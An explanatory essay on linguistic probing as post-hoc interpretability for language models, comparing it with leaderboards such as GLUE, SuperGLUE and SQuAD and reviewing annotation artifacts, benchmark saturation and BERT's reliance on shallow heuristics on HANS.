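# Linguistic probing as post-hoc interpretability: what it shows about language models that leaderboards do not

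## Language models, leaderboards and linguistic tests

Linguistic probing tests a trained language model for one linguistic phenomenon at a time, such as negation or subject-verb agreement. Researchers take the test sentences, or their labels, from the work of linguists, who have spent decades describing which sentences are acceptable and how their meaning depends on their form. Leaderboards, a more familiar way to evaluate models, rank them publicly by overall score on a shared set of tasks. In a University of Toronto doctoral thesis, *Integrating Linguistic Theory and Neural Language Models*, Li (2022) argued that leaderboards help people build and choose better models, while probing helps them understand the models already in wide use.

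### How a language model assigns probabilities

A language model is a neural network that predicts words from their context. For any context, it gives a probability to every item in its vocabulary, and the probabilities add up to one. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *N-gram Language Models*, give the example "The water of Walden Pond is so beautifully ...", where "blue" or "clear" is a likely next word and "refrigerator" is not.

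The model gets these numbers from training on text. As Millière (2024), in *Language Models as Models of Language*, describes the procedure, the network starts out no better than chance. It receives a stretch of text and predicts the next word, and the training program compares the prediction with the word that actually follows. The program then adjusts the network's parameters so that the same context would produce a smaller error next time. Nobody supplies rules of grammar. If the network comes to treat singular and plural subjects differently, that is because doing so improves its predictions. (Strictly, models predict tokens, which are often whole words but sometimes pieces of them: GPT-3 splits "linguistics" into "ling", "u" and "istics".)

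The network's layers sit between the input and the prediction. The network first turns each word into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and each layer then computes a new vector for each word. The vector for a given word at a given layer is called a hidden state. BERT, a model that Google released in 2018, has 12 layers in its standard version, so the five words "The car behind those trees" produce 60 hidden states, not counting those for the markers that BERT adds to its input. Nearly all current models use the Transformer design, in which a mechanism called self-attention mixes information between words, so the hidden state for "trees" can also carry information about "car", three words earlier. The numbers in a vector have no labels, and a person can't learn anything directly from reading them.

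Language models differ in which words each hidden state depends on. In a decoder, such as any model in OpenAI's GPT family, each hidden state depends only on the word itself and the words before it, and the model predicts the next word. In an encoder, such as BERT or its successor RoBERTa, each hidden state depends on the whole sentence. Predicting the next word would be pointless for an encoder, since that word is already in its input, so BERT's developers hid some of the words and trained the network to fill them in from the context on both sides. Most current language models are decoders, but much of the probing literature concerns BERT, which Millière attributes to its wide availability.

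### Surprisal and perplexity

Many linguistic tests need a measure of how unexpected a word is. The usual one is surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the word in its context:

surprisal(wᵢ) = −log₂ P(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁)

With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit. A word with probability 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, and each halving of the probability adds another. Suppose a decoder processes the sentence "The car stopped" and gives the three words these (invented) probabilities:

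| Word | Probability given the words before it | Surprisal |
|---|---|---|
| The | 1/4 | 2 bits |
| car | 1/64 | 6 bits |
| stopped | 1/16 | 4 bits |

The probability of the whole sentence is the product of the three, 1/4096. Because surprisals add when probabilities multiply, the sentence has a total surprisal of 12 bits and a mean of 4 bits per word. Perplexity is the base of the logarithm raised to the power of the mean surprisal, here 2⁴ = 16. One can think of it as the number of equally likely words the model is choosing among on average, since a model that always gave the right word a probability of 1/16 would also have a perplexity of 16. A lower perplexity is better. Li's thesis uses "perplexity" for the sum of surprisals rather than the standard exponential of their mean. That sum would be 12 in this example, and it grows with the length of the sentence.

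Perplexity measures how well a model predicts a body of text. It is a crude test of grammar because rare words lower a sentence's probability just as errors do. In Li's examples, a model may well assign a lower probability to the grammatical sentence "Those narwhals come from Tuktoyaktuk" than to the ungrammatical "The car are yellow".

Encoders do not process a sentence from left to right, so they do not give it a probability in the sense above. Li describes a common substitute, in which the researcher hides each word in turn, records the log-probability the model gives it, and adds up the results. This score is good enough for comparing two sentences within one encoder, but it cannot be compared directly with a decoder's perplexity, because the encoder sees the words on both sides of the hidden word.

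### How a leaderboard works

The General Language Understanding Evaluation (GLUE) was for a time the best-known leaderboard for language models. *GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018) combines nine English tasks from existing datasets, such as deciding whether a film review is positive or negative, or whether one sentence follows from another. A team trains its system on the public training data, runs it on test questions whose answers the organisers mostly keep private, and uploads the predictions to a website. The site returns a score for each task and ranks systems by their average over the nine. Teams usually start from a general language model such as BERT and fine-tune it, meaning they train it a little further on the data for each task. The score therefore measures the fine-tuned system rather than the language model alone.

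GLUE remained a hard test for about a year. By early July 2019 the best system averaged 88.4, against 87.1 for human non-experts. Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2019), in *SuperGLUE*, replaced it with eight harder tasks. They chose these from about 30 proposals, discarding any that were too easy for a BERT baseline or too hard for untrained people. In one task, the system reads "My body cast a shadow over the grass" and chooses whether the cause was the sun rising or someone cutting the grass. In another, it decides whether "board" has the same sense in "Room and board" and "He nailed boards across the windows". The designers had no principled way to weight the tasks, so they counted all eight equally. In January 2021, some 20 months after SuperGLUE's release, Microsoft reported that a single DeBERTa model had scored 89.9 on it, just above the human baseline of 89.8.

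The Stanford Question Answering Dataset (SQuAD) tests a single task rather than averaging several. A system receives a Wikipedia paragraph and a question, and has to pick out the words in the paragraph that answer it. *Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018) introduced SQuAD 2, which adds over 50,000 questions that look answerable from the paragraph but are not, so a system must also abstain when the paragraph has no answer. A strong system that scored 86% on the earlier version scored 66% on SQuAD 2. (These are F1 scores, which give partial credit for answers that overlap with the correct one; the leaderboard also reports exact matches.) Stanford does not release the test questions, so teams submit their models and Stanford runs them. The first entry to beat the human score on both measures dates from March 2019, nine months after the paper. The top entry, from June 2021,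 has an F1 of 93.2, compared with 89.5 for people.

Researchers call a benchmark saturated when the leading systems all score too high for it to distinguish them. These three leaderboards are now of historical interest, but newer ones still use a shared test, one headline score per system and a ranking.

GLUE also contained a linguistic test of the other kind. Its designers wrote 1,100 examples by hand, each a pair of sentences tagged with the linguistic phenomenon it tests, and systems had to decide whether the first sentence entails the second. For example, "I have never seen a hummingbird" entails "I have never seen a hummingbird not flying", but the reverse does not hold. That pair is tagged as double negation. Wang and colleagues meant this set for analysing errors and kept it out of the ranking. In the summer of 2019, when systems had already passed the human average on the main tasks,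 performance on the diagnostic set was 0.42, where 0 is uninformed guessing and people scored 0.80. Systems had improved on double negation but still gave wrong answers on sentences whose meaning depends on "or". The comparison somewhat favours people, because the annotators for this set were six language-processing researchers, while the human average on the main tasks came from non-experts, but the gap is still large, and the headline score did not show it.

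### One sentence, two probes

There are two broad ways to probe a model. A behavioural probe uses only the model's outputs on carefully built inputs, while a representational probe tests what one can recover from its hidden states. The phrase "The car behind those trees", which Li uses to illustrate agreement, will be the example for both.

An English verb agrees with the head of its subject, not with the nearest noun. In "The car behind those trees is yellow", the head is "car". Linguists call "trees" an attractor because it stands between the subject and the verb and has the opposite number. In a behavioural probe of a decoder, the researcher feeds in "The car behind those trees" and compares the probabilities of "is" and "are" as the next word. If the model gives 0.20 to "is" and 0.05 to "are", it passes, even if "was" scores higher than either. For an encoder, the researcher adds the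 rest of the sentence and hides the verb: "The car behind those trees ___ yellow". The two completed sentences form a minimal pair, which differs in a single respect and has one acceptable member. Both sentences share every word except the verb, which largely removes the effect of rare words on the comparison.

In test sentences for decoders, everything that determines the right answer has to come before the critical word. One sentence proves little about any model, so researchers test hundreds or thousands, with different nouns and with singular and plural in both positions. They report how often the model prefers the correct verb, which would be 50% of the time if it were guessing.

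Millière recounts that Linzen and colleagues ran this test in 2016 on an LSTM, an older type of network that processes words one after another. The version trained only to predict words did much worse than chance on sentences with four attractors, as expected if it was following the nearby nouns. Three years later, Yoav Goldberg found that BERT performed the task nearly perfectly, with no visible drop as the number of attractors increased.

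People make agreement errors too. Someone who says "the car behind those trees are yellow" probably still knows the rule of English agreement, and would correct the sentence on hearing it again. Noam Chomsky's distinction between competence and performance covers such cases. Competence is a speaker's idealised knowledge of the grammar, and performance is the actual use of language, in which limited memory, distraction and slips of the tongue interfere. Whether the distinction applies to language models is disputed, but it is why researchers hesitate to treat a failed test as proof of missing knowledge.

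A representational probe tests whether a model's hidden states contain the subject's grammatical number, regardless of which verb the model chooses. In *Processing and Representation of Linguistic Properties in Large Language Models*, Rocchetti and Ferrara describe the usual method, which trains a small separate model, called a probing classifier, to predict a linguistic label.

1. Collect many sentences and label each one "singular" or "plural" according to its subject.
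2. Run them through the language model without changing any of its parameters, and save one hidden state per sentence from a chosen layer. In a decoder the state for "trees" is a natural choice, because the prediction of the verb starts from that position.
3. Train the classifier on most of the saved vectors. The simplest kind multiplies each number in the vector **h** by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and answers "plural" if the total **w**·**h** + b is above zero.
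4. Measure its accuracy on the sentences left out of the training.

The test sentences should include cases where the subject and the nearest noun differ in number. Otherwise, the classifier could succeed by detecting the number of the nearest noun instead of the subject's. With a balanced set, high accuracy suggests that the hidden states encode the subject's number. Low accuracy is harder to interpret, because the information may be missing or may be in a form that such a simple classifier cannot extract.

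The two probes can give different results for the same model. A classifier might recover "singular" from the hidden state for "trees" while the model still gives "are" the higher probability. The information would then be present but would not determine the output. Researchers also disagree about how far to trust a classifier's success at all.

### What kind of explanation a probe gives

Interpretability research tries to explain models in terms that people can understand. In *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP*, Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2021) classify these methods in two ways, both of which matter for Li's argument.

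Interpretability can be designed into a model or attempted after training. Intrinsic interpretability takes the first approach. For example, a model can answer questions about a paragraph by first producing a short program that a person can read, such as "find the numbers, filter them, take the largest". Post-hoc interpretability tries to explain a trained model that was not designed to be explained, for example by training a classifier on BERT's hidden states. Post-hoc methods suit models already in use and cannot harm their performance, but critics object that they may produce false explanations and doubt that such models can be explained afterwards. Intrinsic methods raise similar doubts. Researchers have reached contradictory conclusions about whether attention weights, which look like a built-in explanation, actually explain anything.

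The other distinction is how much of the model an explanation covers. A local explanation accounts for a single prediction. It might highlight the words in "the year's best and most unpredictable comedy" that led a classifier to label the review positive. A global explanation describes some aspect of the whole model, such as how reliably it makes verbs agree with their subjects when an attractor intervenes. Madsen and colleagues count both behavioural and representational probes as global explanations, because they summarise the model. (They call the representational kind "structural probes", which is also the name of a specific method for recovering syntax trees.) Li cites their survey in describing linguistic probing as a post-hoc method that gives a global view of a model's weaknesses.

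## The argument that linguistic probing is post-hoc interpretability

Leaderboards already let researchers compare models and help practitioners choose one, so it isn't obvious why anyone needs linguistic theory to evaluate a language model. Li raises this question at the start of the thesis and answers it in about a page. The steps are roughly these:

1. Benchmarks saturate. Models overtake the human score while remaining worse than people at the ability in question, and researchers lose trust in the benchmark.
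2. This can happen because models exploit biases in the data. Crowdworkers (people paid online for small tasks) write or label many of the examples, and their habits leave cues to the right answer.
3. Linguistic theory lets a tester control such cues, because linguists have described in detail which sentences are acceptable and how meaning depends on form.
4. Probing aims at a better understanding of models that people already use widely. Building a new model that scores well on the probe matters less.
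5. Linguistic probing is therefore a form of post-hoc interpretability. It gives a global view of a model by identifying its weaknesses.

Li adds that probing is not meant to replace benchmarks, since the two serve different needs. The argument therefore requires only that a high score leaves something out, not that benchmarks are useless. The conclusion needs the most defence because it introduces the idea of explanation, which is absent from the earlier steps.

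### Cues in crowdworkers' sentences

For the claim about biased data, Li cites *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018). It is about natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the premise) entails another (the hypothesis), contradicts it, or does neither. Crowdworkers for two large datasets, SNLI and MultiNLI, received a premise and wrote one hypothesis of each kind. One SNLI premise describes a woman selling bamboo sticks and talking to two men on a loading dock. The entailed hypothesis is that at least three people are on the dock. The neutral one is that she is selling the sticks to provide for her family, and the contradiction is that she is not taking money for any of the sticks.

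Gururangan and colleagues trained a simple classifier that saw only the hypotheses, each as a collection of words and two-word sequences. Nobody can tell whether a hypothesis follows from a premise without seeing the premise, so the classifier should have done little better than always giving the most common label. On SNLI, it was right 67% of the time, compared with 34% for the most common label. On MultiNLI's two test sets, it was right 54% and 52% of the time, compared with about 35% for the most common label.

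The cues come from how people write such sentences quickly. "Nobody", "no" and "never" are signs of a contradiction. Entailed hypotheses tend to replace a specific word with a general one, such as "animal" for "dog". Neutral ones often add a cause or a purpose, which makes them longer. The instructions may have encouraged some of this, since their sample premise was about two dogs running through a field and the sample entailment was "There are animals outdoors."

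Li's example, a model that predicts a contradiction whenever it finds a negation word, covers only a small part of the problem. Of the five words most strongly associated with contradiction in MultiNLI, none appears in more than 7.6% of the contradictions. The classifier must have combined many weak cues, which makes the data hard to clean. If someone deletes every contradiction that contains "no", the word remains in entailed and neutral hypotheses, and a model can learn that "no" rules out a contradiction.

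To test whether full inference systems, which do see the premise, use the same cues, Gururangan and colleagues retrained three of them and split the test questions by whether the premise-blind classifier had got them right. The best system scored 86.5% on SNLI overall, 93.4% on the questions the classifier got right and 72.7% on the rest. They concluded that earlier work had overestimated progress on the task. The gap between the two groups of questions is good evidence that these systems relied on cues, though it doesn't measure how much. Questions that one classifier gets wrong may be harder for other reasons too, and 72.7% is still about twice the accuracy of guessing.

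They suggest balancing the cues across the labels so that no word favours any answer. A well-designed set of minimal pairs has this balance from the start. If "is" completes the acceptable sentence in half of the pairs and "are" in the other half, a model can't raise its score by preferring one verb.

### Do benchmarks still saturate?

Li says that models passed the human score on SQuAD 2 and SuperGLUE within months of their release. That is right for SQuAD 2, but SuperGLUE took about 20 months. Li's source on saturation, *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (Bowman and Dahl, 2021), also says that both were effectively saturated by 2021, even though experts could easily find simple cases on which the leading systems failed.

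Bowman and Dahl also explain how a model can beat the human score without being better than people at the task. Some questions have no agreed answer, such as whether "Ed ate a burrito" entails "Ed ate a sandwich". Most American speakers would say no, but some regulators have argued for yes. A person answers such a question with their own judgement, but a trained model can learn which answer annotators usually give, and so may outscore any individual annotator. In one study they cite, about 20% of the examples in several inference datasets were significantly ambiguous.

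Newer benchmarks can lose their difficulty quickly too. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan et al., January 2025) introduced a test of reasoning across many disciplines, and the best model at the time scored 8% on the full set. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 with tools, so most of the room for improvement disappeared in 22 months. These scores don't establish saturation, because one model's score doesn't show whether the benchmark can still separate the leading models. They also aren't evidence that the gain came from shortcuts.

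Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, turned saturation into something one can measure. On their definition, the top models must be statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest score that seems attainable. Their index compares the gap between the best and the fifth-best model with the noise one would expect in their scores:

SE = √[ s₁(1 − s₁)/√n + s₅(1 − s₅)/√n ]

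S = exp[ −((s₁ − s₅)/SE)² ]

Here s₁ and s₅ are the two models' scores, n is the number of test questions, and SE is the standard error of the gap. S is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with SE, and Akhtar and colleagues count 0.7 or more as high saturation. Of the 60 text benchmarks they examined, 29 reached that level.

The figure of 29 depends heavily on one choice in the formula. On an invented benchmark with 10,000 questions, where the best model scores 90% and the fifth-best 88%, the index is about 0.82, which counts as highly saturated. But the index divides by the square root of n, the number of questions, whereas the usual standard error divides by n. With the usual calculation, the two models are more than four standard errors apart. Akhtar and colleagues used the square root so that a few very large benchmarks would not dominate the results. When they used n itself, only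 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same band out of five, although most of the moves were to a neighbouring band and the order of the benchmarks remained similar. "Nearly half" is therefore a rough estimate, and the index is more trustworthy for ranking benchmarks by saturation than for counting how many are saturated.

Age and size were the most consistent predictors of saturation, which tended to be higher in older benchmarks and lower in larger ones. Keeping the test questions private made no detectable difference, but this is weak evidence because only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. Secrecy should at least help against contamination, where test questions or close variants of them get into a model's training text. The model may then reproduce memorized answers instead of working them out. Akhtar and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that scores on SWE-bench Verified, a programming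 benchmark, increasingly reflected exposure to the code projects its tasks came from. The benchmark also had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions, so scores might plateau below models' actual ability.

They stress that saturation can also be good news, if it means that models have mastered the task. This matters for Li's argument, which assumes that models are less able than their scores suggest. That was true of SQuAD 2 and SuperGLUE in 2021, but it would need to be shown for a benchmark that saturates in 2026.

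The underlying issue is construct validity, meaning whether a test measures what it is meant to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 articles on language-model benchmarks, warns that a high score on a test with low construct validity may be irrelevant or even misleading. Probes also need construct validity, but it is easier to establish for them because "makes verbs agree with their subjects" is a much narrower claim than "understands language". Contamination can affect probes too, since researchers publish their test sentences and later models may train on them. If a probe is built from templates, its designer can generate new sentences with the same structure.

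### What linguistic theory lets a tester control

Li describes an experiment by Yu and Ettinger that shows what control means in practice. They tested whether the hidden states of several Transformer models represent the meaning of a two-word phrase or little more than the words in it. Phrases with similar meanings often share words, so a model could give them similar representations just by registering the overlap. Yu and Ettinger therefore compared phrases with their reversals. "Adult female" means much the same as "female adult", while "law school" and "school law" mean different things. The two phrases in each pair contain the same words, so word overlap can't distinguish the pair with similar meanings from the pair with different ones. The models did poorly when overlap was controlled for in this way.

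A crowdworker would be unlikely to produce such a set by chance, because building one requires knowing that English treats the two kinds of phrase differently and having a particular shortcut in mind. This reliance on the designer is also the main limitation, since designers can rule out only the shortcuts they think of, and the theory has to be right about the sentences.

Bowman and Dahl argue against building general benchmarks in this way. When experts write the examples, the data tend to concentrate on phenomena that researchers already study. This helps diagnose a specific type of failure, but it is counterproductive in a benchmark that should cover everything a task requires. They propose repairing benchmarks with better-checked labels, harder or larger test sets, and measures of social bias. They therefore agree with Li about the problem but propose a different solution. The two proposals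 are compatible, because Li does not offer probes as a general measure of ability.

| | Leaderboard | Linguistic probing |
|---|---|---|
| Question asked | Which system does best on these tasks? | How does this model handle a particular phenomenon? |
| What is held fixed | The tasks, test questions and scoring, while the systems vary | The trained model, while the sentences vary in a controlled way |
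| Who uses the result | Developers, and people choosing a model | Researchers who want to understand a model |
| What counts as success | A higher score than earlier systems | A result that narrows down what the model is doing, whether it passes or fails |
| What a low score leads to | Changing the system or choosing another | Checking the test, then looking for the cue that the model follows |

Probing and leaderboards differ in how they use data, and the same data can serve both. The Corpus of Linguistic Acceptability contains 10,657 sentences from linguistics publications, which the original authors marked as acceptable or unacceptable. It became one of the nine GLUE tasks, where it mainly contributed to an average. Some researchers also rank models by their probing scores, which turns a probe into something close to a leaderboard.

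### From finding weaknesses to explaining a model

Probing is both post-hoc and global, but so is a SuperGLUE score, which also summarises the behaviour of a trained system. Few people would call that score an explanation, so if probing counts as interpretability and leaderboards do not, some other property must distinguish them.

The survey Li cites here only partly supports the argument. Madsen and colleagues count probes as global explanations, but they also say that performance on challenge datasets, which concentrate on cases that are rare in the training data, does not necessarily provide interpretability. Their example is HANS, which tests whether models rely on shortcuts in natural language inference. They argue that an average over the whole set would only have measured robustness, whereas separate scores for each sentence pattern show where the model fails.

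Suppose, for example, that a researcher tests subject-verb agreement on four kinds of sentence in equal numbers. One model always makes the verb agree with the nearest noun, while another picks its verbs at random.

| Start of the sentence | Correct verb | Score if the model follows the nearest noun | Score if it guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| The car behind that tree | is | 100% | 50% |
| The cars behind those trees | are | 100% | 50% |
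| The car behind those trees | is | 0% | 50% |
| The cars behind that tree | are | 0% | 50% |
| All four together | | 50% | 50% |

The overall scores are identical, and only the breakdown shows that one of the models is following a rule.

Madsen and colleagues also require an explanation to reflect the model accurately and to be useful to people. Behavioural probes largely meet the first requirement, since they record what the model does. It is less clear that probing classifiers do, because a powerful classifier with enough data might learn the labels by itself. There is hardly any evidence about whether either kind of probe is useful to people, which Madsen and colleagues find worrying. The HANS study recruited people only to check the test sentences, and did not test whether the results helped anyone to understand a model.

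An experiment could give people a model's scores for each linguistic pattern and ask them to predict its answers to new sentences. Madsen and colleagues describe a similar experiment for a different method, which selects a few predictions and highlights the words that mattered in each. Participants had to choose between a classifier trained on biased data and one trained on curated data. When the method selected the examples, 89% chose the better classifier, compared with 75% when the examples were selected randomly.

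A more basic objection is that a list of failures describes a model without explaining it. It can show that a model has trouble with negation, for example, but not why. Li concedes part of this, writing that when a probe gives different results for two models, it is often impossible to explain the difference satisfactorily, because the ways models differ, such as their training objectives, are far removed from the concepts of linguistics. Baroni (2021), in *On the proper role of linguistically-oriented deep net analysis in linguistic theorizing*, describes most such research as an important "sanity check". It confirms that networks handle well-known patterns, but without an understanding of the mechanism it can't predict anything new.

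Part of the disagreement is about the word "explain". Madsen and colleagues quote one definition of interpretability that includes presenting a model in terms people understand, and another that defines it as understanding the cause of a decision. A list of weaknesses can satisfy the first definition but can't satisfy the second by itself.

The best reply is that a controlled probe can identify causes in the input. In the table above, "The car behind that tree" and "The car behind those trees" differ only in the number of the second noun (with its "that" or "those"). If the model switches from "is" to "are", that change caused the switch. The researcher can then say why the model got a given sentence wrong and predict its errors on untested sentences. This is an explanation, although it doesn't identify which parts of the network are responsible. It also depends on the design of the probe,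 since a study that reports only a score of 60% on negation has not ruled out any account of how the model arrives at its answers.

Baroni gives an example of what knowing the mechanism can add. With Lakretz and colleagues, he examined LSTMs cell by cell and found that they handled agreement in two ways. A few cells stored the number of the subject until the verb arrived, but could hold only one number at a time. A second system, spread over many cells, relied on nearby words. Consider this sentence:

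*The kid that the dogs near the toy like is tired.*

"Kid" occupies the storage cells, so the network has to use the second system for "dogs", and that system is misled by "toy". The networks should therefore get the inner verb wrong ("likes") but the outer verb right ("is"), even though the outer verb is further from its subject. The researchers found this pattern in LSTMs and, more weakly, in people. Nobody would have predicted it from a list of failures. But the project took about four years, and by the end many researchers considered LSTMs obsolete. Behavioural probes explain less, but researchers can run them on a new model soon after its release.

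### Models as evidence about language

Li's thesis also contains a study in the opposite direction, which uses a model to answer a question in linguistics. *Word class flexibility* (Li, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) examines words that can be both nouns and verbs, such as "work". Linguists disagree about whether one use derives from the other or such words have no fixed class. Derived words tend to have a narrower range of meanings than the words they come from. If one use does derive from the other, a word should therefore vary more in meaning in its more frequent class.

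To measure this, Li and colleagues took the hidden states that a multilingual version of BERT produced for many occurrences of each word, and calculated how widely these states spread around their average. They began with 37 languages and could make the comparison in 25. The difference was statistically significant in 20 of these, and in all 20 the more frequent class varied more. This supports derivation, but most of the 25 languages are Indo-European, and the result depends somewhat on the model. In English, BERT and its multilingual version agreed, but an older model, ELMo, gave a significant result in the opposite direction on Wikipedia text.

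Baroni doubts that research on neural networks has had much effect on linguistics so far. In May 2021 he went through the 514 citations of the 2016 paper by Linzen and colleagues on agreement in LSTMs, and found that only six came from theoretical linguistics, three of them opinion pieces. He then checked 37 recent papers from a popular archive of linguistics preprints, and none cited work on deep learning.

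Baroni blames this partly on the usual argument for why linguists should care, which is that if a network learns a rule from text alone, children may not need innate knowledge of that rule. This argument wrongly treats networks as blank slates. Baroni describes an experiment in which Kharitonov and Chaabouni trained four types of network on just four examples, such as "aabaa" → "b". The examples fitted two rules, "give the middle letter" and "give the third letter". On longer inputs, where the rules disagree, two types of network strongly preferred the first rule and the other two preferred the second, because each type's design favoured one rule before it saw any data. Baroni would rather treat each type of network as a linguistic theory that predicts what speakers find acceptable.

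Researchers rarely choose a network for linguistic reasons. At a 2018 workshop on analysing neural networks, 12 of the 13 relevant papers studied LSTMs. Two years later, all nine studied Transformers, and none gave a linguistic reason for the choice. Baroni considers this a serious weakness, but it fits well with Li's account, in which the purpose of probing is to understand whichever models people are using.

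The word-class study uses BERT to measure differences in meaning and makes no claim about how children learn, so the blank-slate problem does not affect it. It does depend on whether distances between hidden states correspond to differences in meaning. Li and colleagues tested this by asking people to rate how similar the noun and verb senses of 138 words were. "Answer" got the highest possible rating and "ring" the lowest, and the distances in BERT and its multilingual version matched the ratings better than those in the other models. All 138 words were English, so the distances were not checked this way for the other 24 languages.

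## Inference heuristics in BERT behind a high benchmark score

BERT correctly answers about 84% of a standard benchmark for natural language inference. On sentence pairs where a simple word-matching rule gives the wrong answer, its accuracy is below 20%, although guessing would give 50%. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) measured this gap in *Right for the Wrong Reasons* with their own test set, HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems).

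### The benchmark

The benchmark is MultiNLI, usually shortened to MNLI, one of the two crowdsourced datasets for natural language inference (NLI) in which Gururangan and colleagues found cue words. A system has to label each pair of premise and hypothesis as entailment, contradiction or neutral. Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017), in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, took its premises from ten kinds of American English, including fiction, travel guides and telephone conversations. The dataset has 433,000 pairs, including these:

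| Premise | Hypothesis | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Finally she turned back to him. | She turned to him. | Entailment |
| You outwitted me. | You have never outwitted me. | Contradiction |
| I am a lacto-vegetarian. | I enjoy eating cheese too much to abstain from dairy. | Neutral |

Only five of MNLI's ten genres appear in its training data, so the benchmark also tests systems on unfamiliar kinds of text. The best of the three systems that Williams and colleagues trained on MNLI did about equally well on both, scoring 72.3% on familiar genres and 72.1% on unfamiliar ones. But crowdworkers wrote hypotheses in much the same way for every genre, so changing the genre does little to expose a model that relies on their writing habits.

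### Three suspected shortcuts

Every word of "She turned to him" also appears in its premise. A model could label that pair correctly just by checking for this, without working out who turned to whom. McCoy and colleagues suspected that models were using three rules of this kind:

| Heuristic | The premise entails any hypothesis that ... | Example where this is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | uses only words from the premise | "The doctor was paid by the actor" → "The doctor paid the actor" |
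| Subsequence | is an unbroken stretch of the premise | "The doctor near the actor danced" → "The actor danced" |
| Constituent | is a complete grammatical unit of the premise, such as a clause | "If the artist slept, the actor ran" → "The artist slept" |

Each rule in the table is a special case of the one above it. All three work well on MNLI. Among training pairs whose hypothesis uses only words from the premise, 2,158 are labeled entailment and 261 are not. The constituent heuristic is right 1,004 times and wrong 58 times. About half of the 261 exceptions have a negation in the premise but not in the hypothesis ("I don't care" and "I care"), so a model could keep the heuristic and add a separate rule for negation.

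Those 261 pairs make up less than 0.1% of the training set. If the test set has a similar proportion, a model could get every such pair wrong and lose less than 0.1 percentage points of accuracy.

### How HANS separates the heuristics from correct inference

To build HANS, McCoy and colleagues wrote ten templates for each heuristic and generated 1,000 sentence pairs from each template, 30,000 in all. Each heuristic gives the right answer for five of its templates and the wrong answer for the other five. One template where the subsequence heuristic fails produces "The lawyer by the actor ran", which does not entail "The actor ran".

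They also tried to rule out other ways of getting the answer. Any noun in their core vocabulary can plausibly be the subject or object of the verbs, so a model can't reject a hypothesis for being absurd, as it could with "The book read the student". For examples that depend on a verb taking a particular construction, they chose verbs that appear in that construction at least 50 times in MNLI's training data. They merged contradiction and neutral into "non-entailment" because the two were hard to tell apart in many pairs. The two resulting labels are equally common, so chance accuracy is 50%.

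After fine-tuning on MNLI, BERT had these accuracies on HANS:

| Heuristic | Where the heuristic is right | Where the heuristic is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 95% | 16% |
| Subsequence | 99% | 4% |
| Constituent | almost 100% | 16% |

(Madsen and colleagues give the figures in the last column as 17%, 5% and 17%, with 83% on MNLI.)

The six cells average about 55%, which by itself would show only that BERT is not robust on unusual sentences. The individual cells rule out guessing, because BERT labelled nearly everything as entailment, as it would if it relied on the heuristics. It does not do this on MNLI, where scoring 84% requires using all three labels.

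HANS is less good at showing which of the three heuristics a model follows. Because the heuristics are nested, a model that only checks for lexical overlap fails in all three rows. The Decomposable Attention model, also tested in the study, must be doing this because it has no information about word order. BERT's behaviour is less uniform. It was right on 39% of the non-entailed pairs with conjunctions, such as "The actor and the doctor saw the artist" and "The actor saw the doctor", but on none where the hypothesis swapped subject and object. It labelled the clause after "if" or a similar word as non-entailed about half the time, but never did so for the main clause ("the actor ran" in the table's example), which might also be false.

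Two older systems ranked in one order on MNLI and in the opposite order on cases where the constituent heuristic fails. The Decomposable Attention model scored 72% on MNLI, and SPINN, which processes sentences using their syntax trees, scored 67%. On the cases where the heuristic fails, SPINN was right about 10% of the time and the Decomposable Attention model 3%. Both scores are very poor, but SPINN relied on the heuristic slightly less despite its lower benchmark score.

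People also find HANS harder than MNLI. McCoy and colleagues gave a sample of HANS to crowdworkers, who averaged 76%, excluding those who failed simple control questions (more than half of the participants). Crowdworkers on MNLI scored 92% in another study. But the HANS crowdworkers did about equally well on entailed pairs (75%) and non-entailed pairs (77%), so the heuristics don't explain their mistakes. Three linguists who did not know the project scored 97%, which suggests that the sentences are not too hard to judge correctly.

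### A hundred copies of BERT

All of BERT's figures above come from a single fine-tuned copy. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) repeated the fine-tuning 100 times, starting from the same pre-trained BERT and using the same MNLI data. They varied only the order of the examples and the random starting weights of the small classifier on top of BERT.

| Test | Lowest run | Mean | Highest run |
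|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 83.6% | 84% | 84.8% |
| HANS, where lexical overlap is wrong | 5% | 28% | 55% |
| HANS, where subsequence is wrong | 1% | 5% | 14% |
| HANS, where constituent is wrong | 3% | 13% | 24% |

On subject-object swaps alone, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66% across runs. The original score of 0% was therefore partly due to the random seed, and another seed could have led to a much milder conclusion. BERT failed on passives in every run, getting at most 4% of the non-entailed ones right.

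Someone choosing among these 100 models by their MNLI scores would not have known that they differed. On average, two runs gave the same label to 93% of the MNLI pairs. The result also limits what a probe can explain, because a HANS score describes one trained copy and a claim about "BERT" requires testing many. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), Juneja and colleagues later found that the copies that do relatively well on lexical overlap and those that fail lie in separate basins of the loss landscape. A basin is a region of parameter values where the training error is low, with higher error around it. This suggests that fine-tuning can end in two distinct kinds of solution, which the benchmark score does not distinguish.

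The heuristics also affect ordinary MNLI sentences. All 100 copies mislabeled the same 526 pairs. In one pair, the premise describes a man who leaves one horse behind and borrows another from his uncle, and the hypothesis swaps the horses' names.

### What added training data repaired

If training on MNLI leads BERT to use the heuristics, changing the training data should make it rely on them less. In their original study, McCoy and colleagues enlarged MNLI's training set by about 8%, adding 30,000 pairs built like those in HANS. BERT then did very well on HANS, and its MNLI score rose slightly, from 84.1% to 84.4%.

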